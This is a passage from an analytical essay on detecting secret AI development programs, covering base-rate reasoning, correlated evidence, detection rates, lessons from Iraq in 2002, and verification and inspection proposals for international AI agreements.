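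The same arithmetic undermines screening systems for much more common problems. iBorderCtrl, a European project, tried to detect lying travelers with software. The software caught 74 percent of liars and wrongly flagged 24 percent of honest people. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) applies Bayes' rule to these figures, assuming that 5 percent of travelers lie. Among 1,000 travelers, the software would then flag 37 liars and 232 honest people, so only 14 percent of its flags would be correct.

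Nobody knows the base rate of hidden AI programs, so the "two" in the example is a guess. Astronomers who look for alien radio signals have the same problem, since they have no confirmed case either. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives the example of ten artificial signals among a million. An algorithm that misclassifies one natural signal in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Reducing that to about one would require an error rate of one in a million, which a search of 20,000 organizations could not measure.

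It is often easier to raise the base rate by searching a smaller group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips. Suppose a state has secretly moved 30 of 3,000 such people to a hidden program. A search with the same error rates would flag 27 of them and about 30 others, so nearly half its flags would be right. With 30,000 people on the list, which is closer to Scher's later estimate, only 8 percent would be right. But a short list would leave out recent graduates like many of those who built DeepSeek's models.

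### Why a second flag may add little

Suppose the analysts add a second signal of the same quality. If the two signals' false alarms are independent, the second signal removes 99 percent of the first's false alarms, and about 45 percent of the remaining flags are real. But if the second signal misfires on 30 percent of the organizations that the first wrongly flagged, its likelihood ratio for flagged organizations is only 3 (90 divided by 30), and nearly all the remaining flags are still false.

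| Evidence required | Real programs flagged | Innocent organizations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
| Two independent signals | 1.62 | 2 | 45% |
| Two signals that share 30% of their false alarms | 1.62 | 60 | 2.6% |

Papers, job advertisements and tenders from one institute are rarely independent evidence, because they often have the same cause. A weather center, for example, can produce all three innocently when it gets a new forecasting computer. It will request bids for AI chips, advertise for engineers who can program them and later publish papers about the results.

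Mistakes in the data, such as merging two institutes with similar names, can also create several signals at once. Analysts can add more misleading signals by searching a flagged institute much harder than its neighbors. They will usually find something else that looks odd, but they might have found as much at the neighbors if they had searched them as hard.

Some systems instead count red flags and raise an alarm only when the count reaches a set minimum. According to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), false alarms fall very quickly once that minimum exceeds the number of red flags an innocent person would have by chance. But once it exceeds the number expected of a real target, the system also misses more and more real targets.

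Suppose an innocent organization has one red flag on average and a hidden program has six, and that both counts follow the Poisson distribution. Among the same 20,000 organizations, the results would be:

| Minimum number of red flags | Real programs flagged | Innocent organizations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 380 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 1.1 | 12 | 8.5% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 71% |

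With a minimum of eight red flags, most of the organizations the search identifies do have hidden programs, but it misses about three-quarters of hidden programs. The table's figures also depend on an innocent organization's red flags occurring independently. If they come in groups, as the weather center's do, many more innocent organizations will reach eight.

Analysts can allow for common causes with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which others and how strongly. In the example, "new forecasting computer" would have arrows to the tender, the advertisement and the paper. If analysts learn that the computer exists, all three become weaker evidence of a secret program.

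*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) uses such a diagram to model a nuclear inspection. The inspectors want to know whether an object is a weapon, but the host country supplies the measuring devices and may have tampered with some of them. The inspectors choose one or two devices from a pool, and the model combines the chance of choosing one that was tampered with and the other evidence. A similar diagram for hidden AI programs would need many probabilities that nobody has measured, but drawing it would at least make analysts state which signals they consider independent.

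The best second signal usually comes from a different kind of source, such as a satellite picture or a person who has worked at the site. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will fill the information environment with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important. A government that publishes many fake tenders can't easily make an engineer give a matching account of the laboratory, although human sources can lie too.

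### What a quiet year proves

Bayes' rule also applies to silence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a country has a hidden program, or odds of 1 to 19, and that monitoring would catch such a program within a year 40 percent of the time. A year then passes without a confirmed flag. Silence is certain if there is no program and has a 60 percent chance if there is one, so the odds fall to 0.6 to 19, a probability of about 3.1 percent.

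If good concealment cuts the chance of detection to 10 percent, a year without a detection lowers the analyst's estimate that a program exists only from 5 percent to about 4.5 percent. Silence is good evidence of absence only when a real program would probably have been noticed. The CIA analysts who doubted the Soviet biological weapons program went wrong because they assumed that an advanced program would have come to light.

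Five quiet years would lower the estimate to 0.4 percent if monitoring had an independent 40 percent chance of detecting a program each year. The chances usually aren't independent, because a program that hides well in its first year will probably hide well in its fifth. Suppose half of all possible programs are too well concealed for the search ever to find, and the search catches the others at 40 percent a year. After five quiet years the chance of a hidden program is still 2.8 percent, and more quiet years will never bring it below about 2.6 percent. Silence across several kinds of record has the same weakness, since a single security office may have vetted the papers, job advertisements and tenders.

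People who start with very different suspicions will still disagree after a year in which monitoring finds nothing. If monitoring has a 40 percent chance of detecting a program that exists, someone who began with a 50 percent estimate should lower it to 37.5 percent, while the first analyst is at 3.1 percent. Better monitoring would bring their estimates closer together, but they would need years of it to agree.

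### Estimating the chance of detection

The most direct way to estimate the chance of detection is a back-test. Researchers take programs that later came to light, run the search on only the records available before each disclosure, and count how many programs it finds.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes such a test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. With only four small sites, software that could find half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The test also covered only sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the owner actively conceals a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go unnoticed.

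Arms control has a longer record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no clear case of a state breaking a nuclear test ban, though it leaves open whether a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979 was a secret test. Safeguards on nuclear material did worse. According to the same paper, they repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, especially before the 1990s, although in every known case the state abandoned the weapons program or others discovered it before it produced a bomb.

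The main weakness of back-tests is that they can use only known programs, which were probably easier to find than average. Programs that insiders exposed are a fairer test than those that documents exposed. For example, researchers could give the software Chinese records from before 2025 and see whether it flags the Shenzhen laboratory that built the chipmaking machine.

For a fair result, they would have to use a language model whose training data ended before the exposure. A model trained on more recent news could identify that laboratory and DeepSeek from its training data, without any help from the records.

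Chip smuggling offers a rough check on how much investigators miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence in indictments and news reports that smugglers had diverted a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. It estimates the true total at 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. Investigators would have documented about 45 percent of the chips if the median is right, and less than a fifth if the highest figure is. They probably find a smaller share of hidden programs, because evidence that chips disappeared often doesn't show who is using them.

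Exercises with invented programs could provide larger samples. One team would invent the programs, each with staff, suppliers and a cover story, and add their papers, job advertisements and tenders to a copy of a real database. Another team would search the copy without knowing how many invented programs it contained. Nobody appears to have published such an exercise for AI.

If the searchers found 12 of 30 mock programs, the estimated detection rate would be 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 23 to 59 percent. Even this wide range would be good enough for many purposes. A quiet year would lower a 5 percent suspicion to 3.9 percent at the lower limit and 2.1 percent at the upper limit. A bigger worry is that the mock programs might be unrealistic, because the team that invents them might leave only the traces it expects real ones to leave.

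Without such tests, analysts have to rely on expert judgment about which methods look promising. Scher, for example, ranks 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, based on an informal assessment of their costs and benefits. That ranking can help a government decide what to fund, but it can't supply the 40 percent in the calculation.

### How long could a project stay secret?

If monitoring catches 40 percent of the remaining hidden programs each year, it will find half of them in about 16 months. At 10 percent a year, finding half takes more than six and a half years. Published estimates depend just as heavily on their assumptions.

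*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives a formula for the risk that a secret nuclear program escapes discovery over a period of *T* years:

R(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) × [1 − P(t)] dt

Here λ is the rate at which states attempt secret programs, and P is the chance of detecting one. P depends on whether detection or concealment technology is ahead, and is 50 percent when the two are level. If states attempt one secret program every 20 years on average, the formula gives a ten-year risk of 0.25 when P is 50 percent and 0.05 when P is 90 percent.

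The model sets the strength of the link between technology and detection to match the International Atomic Energy Agency's target of a roughly 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. That figure is a goal rather than a measured success rate, and inspectors who can count declared material have an easier job than those looking for a secret plant. The formula also leaves out how long discovery takes, so it can't show whether a program would last one year or nine.

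Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, starts with a deadline and calculates the effort needed to meet it. The question is how many buildings US inspectors would have to visit for a 95 percent chance of finding part of a secret training network within two years. Parshall chose two years because a longer training run wouldn't be worth starting, as a later one with better chips and methods would overtake it. (That assumes the slower progress expected under an agreement.)

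The smallest site Parshall considers has 16 H100s and uses about as much electricity as 20 American homes. It would stand out on its own meter because it runs day and night. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, used similar methods against cannabis growers who were stealing power for sites of about this size, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent. But an AI site could share a meter with a factory that uses at least five times as much power. The data would then only narrow down where to look, so inspectors would have to visit. In many of Parshall's scenarios, they would need to make roughly as many visits as US workplace safety inspectors do, about 30,000 a year.

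Splitting a program among many sites makes each one harder to notice but gives inspectors more chances. If there are *k* secret sites and inspectors visit a random fraction *f* of the possible hosts, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one secret site, inspectors must visit 3 percent of the possible hosts if there are 100 secret sites, 26 percent if there are ten, and 95 percent if there is only one. But a single site big enough for a frontier-scale run would need around 20,000 H100s. Only about fifty American industrial plants use enough power to hide a site that size, so inspectors could visit them all.

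These results don't apply to a foreign state that refuses inspections. They also leave out sites that generate their own power, and they rest on the assumption that other inspectors are already checking what declared data centers do. They therefore don't cover the easiest hiding place, a share of a known AI company's computers.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of chips. The group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a hidden project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

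An untraced share of 1.5 percent looks optimistic, given how many chips outsiders can't trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, or 78 percent. Governments could trace many more by demanding customer records from chipmakers, but those records may not cover chips that smugglers have resold. If the untraced share were 5 percent, the hidden project would have more than three times as much computing power, and the decade could be much shorter.

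Estimates based on leaks, such as the 5 percent chance of exposure over three years for a 300-person project at the Shenzhen rate, are also fragile. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that such reasoning fails if AI does most of the research, because an AI workforce may keep secrets better than a human one. The essay compares AI workers to researchers on a North Korean military project who can't leave the site and face frequent polygraph tests. This is a good reason not to rely on leaks, though people still have to supply and run the computers.

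### The favored story: Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended the nuclear program in 1991.

Part of the nuclear case against Iraq rested on its attempts to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Energy Department thought they were more likely to be for artillery rockets, since they matched a type that Iraq already made. Iraq would have ordered tubes for either purpose, so the order by itself hardly favored either explanation. The tubes' exact dimensions were much better evidence, and they pointed to rockets.

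Other parts of the assessment had similar faults. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories depended heavily on one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made it up. Analysts also believed that activity at suspected chemical sites had increased, but a presidential commission reported in 2005 that the apparent increase may have been due to satellites photographing the sites more often. A monitoring system could show a false increase in the same way if it started checking a suspect's website daily instead of monthly.

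The agencies had been badly surprised in 1991, when inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden, so in 2002 many analysts treated missing evidence as a sign of skilful concealment. This reasoning violates Bayes' rule. If finding evidence would raise the probability that a program exists, a proper search that finds nothing must lower it, even if only slightly.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a remedy called analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list several explanations and ask how well each piece of evidence fits each one, instead of collecting support for their favorite. The table shows this method applied, with guessed percentages, to the invented tender from Unit 00417, which wanted 320 AI chips and shared its address with a military weather center and a research institute.

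| Evidence | Chance if the servers train a secret model | Chance if they forecast the weather | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order is for AI chips, not ordinary processors | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| The notice vanished within a week | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| The institute next door is hiring large-model engineers | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| A later maintenance contract names the forecasting department | 2% | 40% | 0.05 |

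If the first three lines are independent, together they raise the odds of a secret model sixfold. The maintenance contract then divides the odds by 20, leaving them lower than at the start. An analyst who only collected suspicious facts would probably not have looked for that contract.

Mandeep Dhami and colleagues tested the method on 50 working intelligence analysts in a 2019 study and found only mixed evidence that it reduced bias. It also can't help if nobody lists the right explanation. In 2002, few analysts seriously considered that Saddam Hussein had got rid of the weapons but wanted Iran to think he might still have them.

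## What use would such monitoring be under an international agreement?

Without an agreement, an analyst who finds a suspicious tender can do little except look for more evidence. Under an agreement, states might have to declare their large AI projects, which would give analysts a list to compare with the public record. A state might also have to answer questions about anything that didn't match.

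Published proposals for verification rely mainly on controls over chips and on evidence from the people who work with those chips, and they give public records only a small role.

### What the proposals include

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an early proposal by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), lists ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centers. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite or aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The others depend on inspections or on chips that report their location or use. The list does not include searches of papers, job advertisements and tenders. But Wasil and colleagues warn that a state could evade inspections by developing its model in an organization that never registered as an AI developer. Searches of these public records might help inspectors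 find such an organization.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well. They would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centers, because only a few companies make advanced chips, while a developer can spread one training run across many sites. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Verification would require special monitoring hardware and a shared data center that both sides had checked.

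*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed verification system. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It has six layers, each of which could verify compliance by itself if it worked fully.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential checks | Many existing chips may not be secure enough |
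| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips, to compare with what the owner declared | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters estimate how much computing took place, and inspectors rerun part of the declared work | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
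| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues list open-source intelligence among 15 supplementary methods that they consider too narrow or too easy to evade to form a layer of verification. They suggest that it could help inspectors choose which sites to visit. It might also reveal forbidden uses of AI through their economic, scientific or military effects, though possibly only after the harm was done.

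This low ranking fits the record so far, since no public search has found a hidden frontier program. But public records could strengthen the whistleblower and interview layers, which work only if inspectors meet the employees who would know about a violation. A government could leave those employees out of the group it presents. Baker and colleagues suggest using publication records and social media to check who the relevant employees are, and checking whether their number is normal for the work. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to its Gemini models. If a company presented only 40 people for a similar project, inspectors would have good reason to ask about the rest.

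Checking names from a known organization is much easier than finding an unknown program, because inspectors have hundreds of names to search instead of millions of documents. Databases would still mix up people with similar names, but a short interview could correct most of those mistakes.

### What newer papers add

Scher, writing in June 2026, expects open sources to work mainly against people who break the rules without hiding it. For covert projects, Scher trusts whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more.

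Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that five include protection for whistleblowers, while only two include monitoring where researchers work. Scher was the lead author of those two, so they are not fully independent support for the idea.

Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that if an agreement fully controlled the supply of new chips, states would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. Old records would then be unusually valuable, because a state preparing its first declaration could stop publishing tenders but couldn't recall the copies foreign analysts had already saved. If a laboratory bought 300 AI chips in 2025 and the declaration left them out, inspectors would have a specific purchase to ask about.

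The smallest purchase that matters would depend on the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Its monitoring threshold for hardware is 16 H100s. Two of the other proposals set the threshold for a ban a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ operations.

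The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in 2025 would be right at the draft treaty's hardware threshold. With those chips, it could reach the treaty's monitoring threshold for training in about 18 days, but it would need around five years to reach the amount of training the treaty would ban. Under the looser proposals, nobody would need to ask about the order. A strict agreement would therefore make far more tenders relevant, but it would also give analysts far more harmless ones to check.

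### How an agreement would change the signals

A ban on frontier research could make some signals clearer, because fewer innocent organizations would produce them. Scher informally estimates that a ban would reduce the effort going into such research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If false alarms fell in the same proportion, a search of 20,000 organizations that would otherwise produce 200 false alarms and 1.8 real finds would produce only 2 to 20 false alarms. Between 8 and 47 percent of flags would then be real, instead of about 1 percent.

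That is probably too optimistic. Companies still allowed to run existing models would keep buying chips and hiring engineers, and anyone who broke the ban would try harder to hide it. An agreement that only required safety tests would hardly reduce false alarms.

Other signals would become less reliable under an agreement. One of Scher's 28 possible measures is to have officials review papers on sensitive AI research before publication. Researchers who obeyed the rules would then publish less, or later, so a gap in their publications would be even weaker evidence of secret work than it is now.

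### From a flag to an inspection

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to unclear evidence in stages. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. If the answer was unsatisfactory, they could investigate the particular site or staff more closely, and then ask for more intrusive access. In an extreme case, they could demand that the state turn off some of its data centers while they investigated.

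In a hypothetical case, an agreement requires its members to declare every site with more than 1,000 AI chips and to submit papers on training methods for review before publication. An international secretariat runs software that searches public records. The software flags an institute of coastal engineering that has no declared site but has published a tender for 1,500 AI chips. Four of the institute's researchers used to write about language models, and none of them has published anything for nine months.

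An analyst reads the original tender and finds an award notice, so the chips have probably arrived. The secretariat asks the government to explain. The government replies that the institute bought the chips for the national university network, which has a declared data center in another city. It adds that the four researchers have written several papers that are awaiting the review the agreement requires.

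The secretariat finds the papers in its own files, which explains the gap in publications. The chips are harder to account for, because the university network declared 6,000 before the purchase of 1,500 new ones and still declares 6,000. The secretariat therefore asks for a visit. Inspectors compare the serial numbers on the supplier's invoice with those in the data center and find that the new chips have replaced 1,500 older ones. The older chips could also train a model, so the inspectors ask to see them too, and find them in a locked storeroom, awaiting sale.

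The secretariat closes the case and records that the institute buys equipment for the network, so that its next order won't trigger the same alert. A government with a hidden program could have given the same written answer. The tender was useful because it led the inspectors to a supplier whose invoice listed serial numbers they could check.

If the government had refused the visit, the secretariat could have looked at satellite images, requested interviews or asked other members for intelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by giving members a right to short-notice inspections of any site in another member state, which can't refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this right, perhaps because such a demand amounts to a public accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Other members could then act without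 proving what the chips were doing.

Inspectors would also have to choose their visits carefully. Wasil and colleagues note that New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. Under a similar limit, if a search raised 200 flags a year, inspectors could follow up fewer than one in ten with a visit. Most cases would have to end with a written answer and some checking of documents, which is feasible because a secretariat could easily send 200 letters.

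### Who would do the monitoring?

National intelligence services, an international secretariat and independent researchers could all search the same public records. They differ mainly in what other information they could add and in who would believe their findings.

| | What it could add to public records | Languages | Why others might distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National intelligence services | Informants and intercepted messages | Usually strong for main rivals, weaker for other countries | They serve one government and often can't reveal their sources |
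| International secretariat | Confidential declarations, inspection results and tips from members | Can recruit from many countries | Members may try to influence or spy on its staff |
| Independent researchers | Specialist knowledge and methods that others can check | Depends on who takes part | Their funding and nationality may affect what they look for |

Baker and colleagues would not want an international AI agency to do its own spying, because that would create new risks for every member. They note that national agencies have often told the IAEA about nuclear violations. States with weak intelligence services could rely partly on stronger ones. A third country might reasonably expect the United States and China to watch each other closely. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese intelligence would supplement the work of a joint technical body.

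A secretariat that relied on a rival's intelligence would have trouble persuading the accused state, particularly after the mistakes about Iraq's weapons in 2002. It could show a public record, such as a tender, to every member without exposing an informant. An intelligence service that heard of a program from a human source could also search for a public document that would let it raise the matter safely. The secretariat would then have to avoid treating the tip and the document as two independent discoveries.

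Independent researchers could start such monitoring before any agreement existed. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), presented at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools used by the nuclear agency. It recommends an AI version of the agency's Open Source Information System. Twice a day, that system collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts that match chosen keywords. Software labels each item by country and facility and predicts its relevance. Analysts, each responsible for certain countries, then spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the labels and discarding mistakes.

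Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because researchers could build it without permission from governments or companies, but the rating doesn't measure how many violations the system would find. The proposed collection includes papers, patents and shipping records, but Krawec doesn't mention tenders or job advertisements. A fully public database would let a violator see which records to remove. Researchers could reduce this risk by publishing the method and most of the documents while keeping recent leads private.

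The 2026 paper *Signals in the Noise*, on detecting AI that escapes human control, describes open-source work as the part of monitoring that people outside intelligence services and frontier companies can do. In practice, whether they can do it depends on where they live. An American researcher can publish a study of Pentagon contracts, but a Chinese researcher who published a similar study of the PLA could face serious trouble.

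Such monitoring could be unfair to open countries. A country with a free press, listed companies and protected whistleblowers would produce more leads than a secretive one, and might receive more questions even if it obeyed the rules. A secretariat could partly correct for this by comparing each country with its own past and making more routine visits where public records are poor. But open countries are not transparent in every way. U.S. federal contracts reveal very little about what the leading American companies train in their own data centers, whereas China's tenders reveal a good deal about military AI.

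### Duties that would improve the records

The most useful duty an agreement could impose would be to declare large projects, because monitors need a list of declared programs to search for hidden ones. Krawec suggests that data center operators could submit inventories of their chips and other hardware to a central authority, which would keep them confidential. Krawec considers this much less feasible than an open database, because no authority yet has the power to demand such inventories.

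Voluntary reports are a middle option. States already give the IAEA extra information, such as trade data, through its Voluntary Reporting Scheme. AI companies could similarly publish summaries of their computing use or announce that they are taking part in outside audits. Krawec rates this as moderately feasible, because companies already publish safety documents about their models and may hope to avoid stricter laws. However, a company would leave out anything it wanted to hide, so voluntary reports are better for building trust in honest companies than for catching dishonest ones.

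None of these proposals appears to require states to publish tenders, although that would be a natural addition. States could agree to announce every public purchase above a certain number of AI chips, or to report sensitive purchases privately to the secretariat. Anyone running a secret program would ignore the rule, but an unreported purchase would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors who discovered one wouldn't have to prove that the chips had trained a forbidden model. The agreement could also require members to keep their procurement databases open to the secretariat, which would make a closure like the one in China in 2023 a violation too.

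Scher suggests that AI companies could keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs and hand over selected ones on request. Several employees from different departments could also regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was taking place. A violator could falsify the records and find employees willing to lie, but each of those employees might later reveal the violation.

Whistleblowers would need protection and a safe way to make contact. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For people in authoritarian states, asylum for themselves and their families might matter more than money. Baker and colleagues recommend that companies regularly send many employees to a building the inspectors control. If every visit lasted the same time,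 the employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

States and companies would have reasonable objections to most of these duties. A list of chips and their locations could help an enemy choose targets, and a record of experiments could help a competitor copy them. A state may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance would make it less safe, a general problem that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Confidential declarations and narrow questions would reduce the danger, but a state would still have to trust the people who received the answers.

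Scher also warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A system that follows researchers from job to job would be especially easy to abuse, and it would probably make the most mistakes about people with common Chinese names. Limiting it to declared organizations and deleting the names of people inspectors had cleared would remove some of the risk, but would also make it harder to find someone who had left a declared organization for a secret one.

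### Where talks stood in December 2026

In early December 2026, governments were discussing AI risks more seriously than before, but they had not agreed to any limits that such monitoring could check. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, which falls far short of negotiating inspections.

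Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side explained how this would work. Papers and tenders would do little to help check such a promise. A tender can show that an army wants software to recommend targets, but not whether an officer will have to approve each strike.

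At a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for an AI risk management framework within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a system of tests and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua adds that he wanted countries to share more information about serious incidents and near misses. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed. The article describes the agreement that American executives signed with Trump in September as mainly self-regulation.

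If countries agreed on a system of tests, monitors would mainly have to find developers who hadn't submitted a model as required. Public records are better suited to this than to finding secret military programs, because many of these developers would be ordinary companies that advertise jobs, have customers and publish papers. The planned US-China channel could also be useful before any treaty exists, if both governments let officials use it to ask about puzzling purchases as well as to report accidents.
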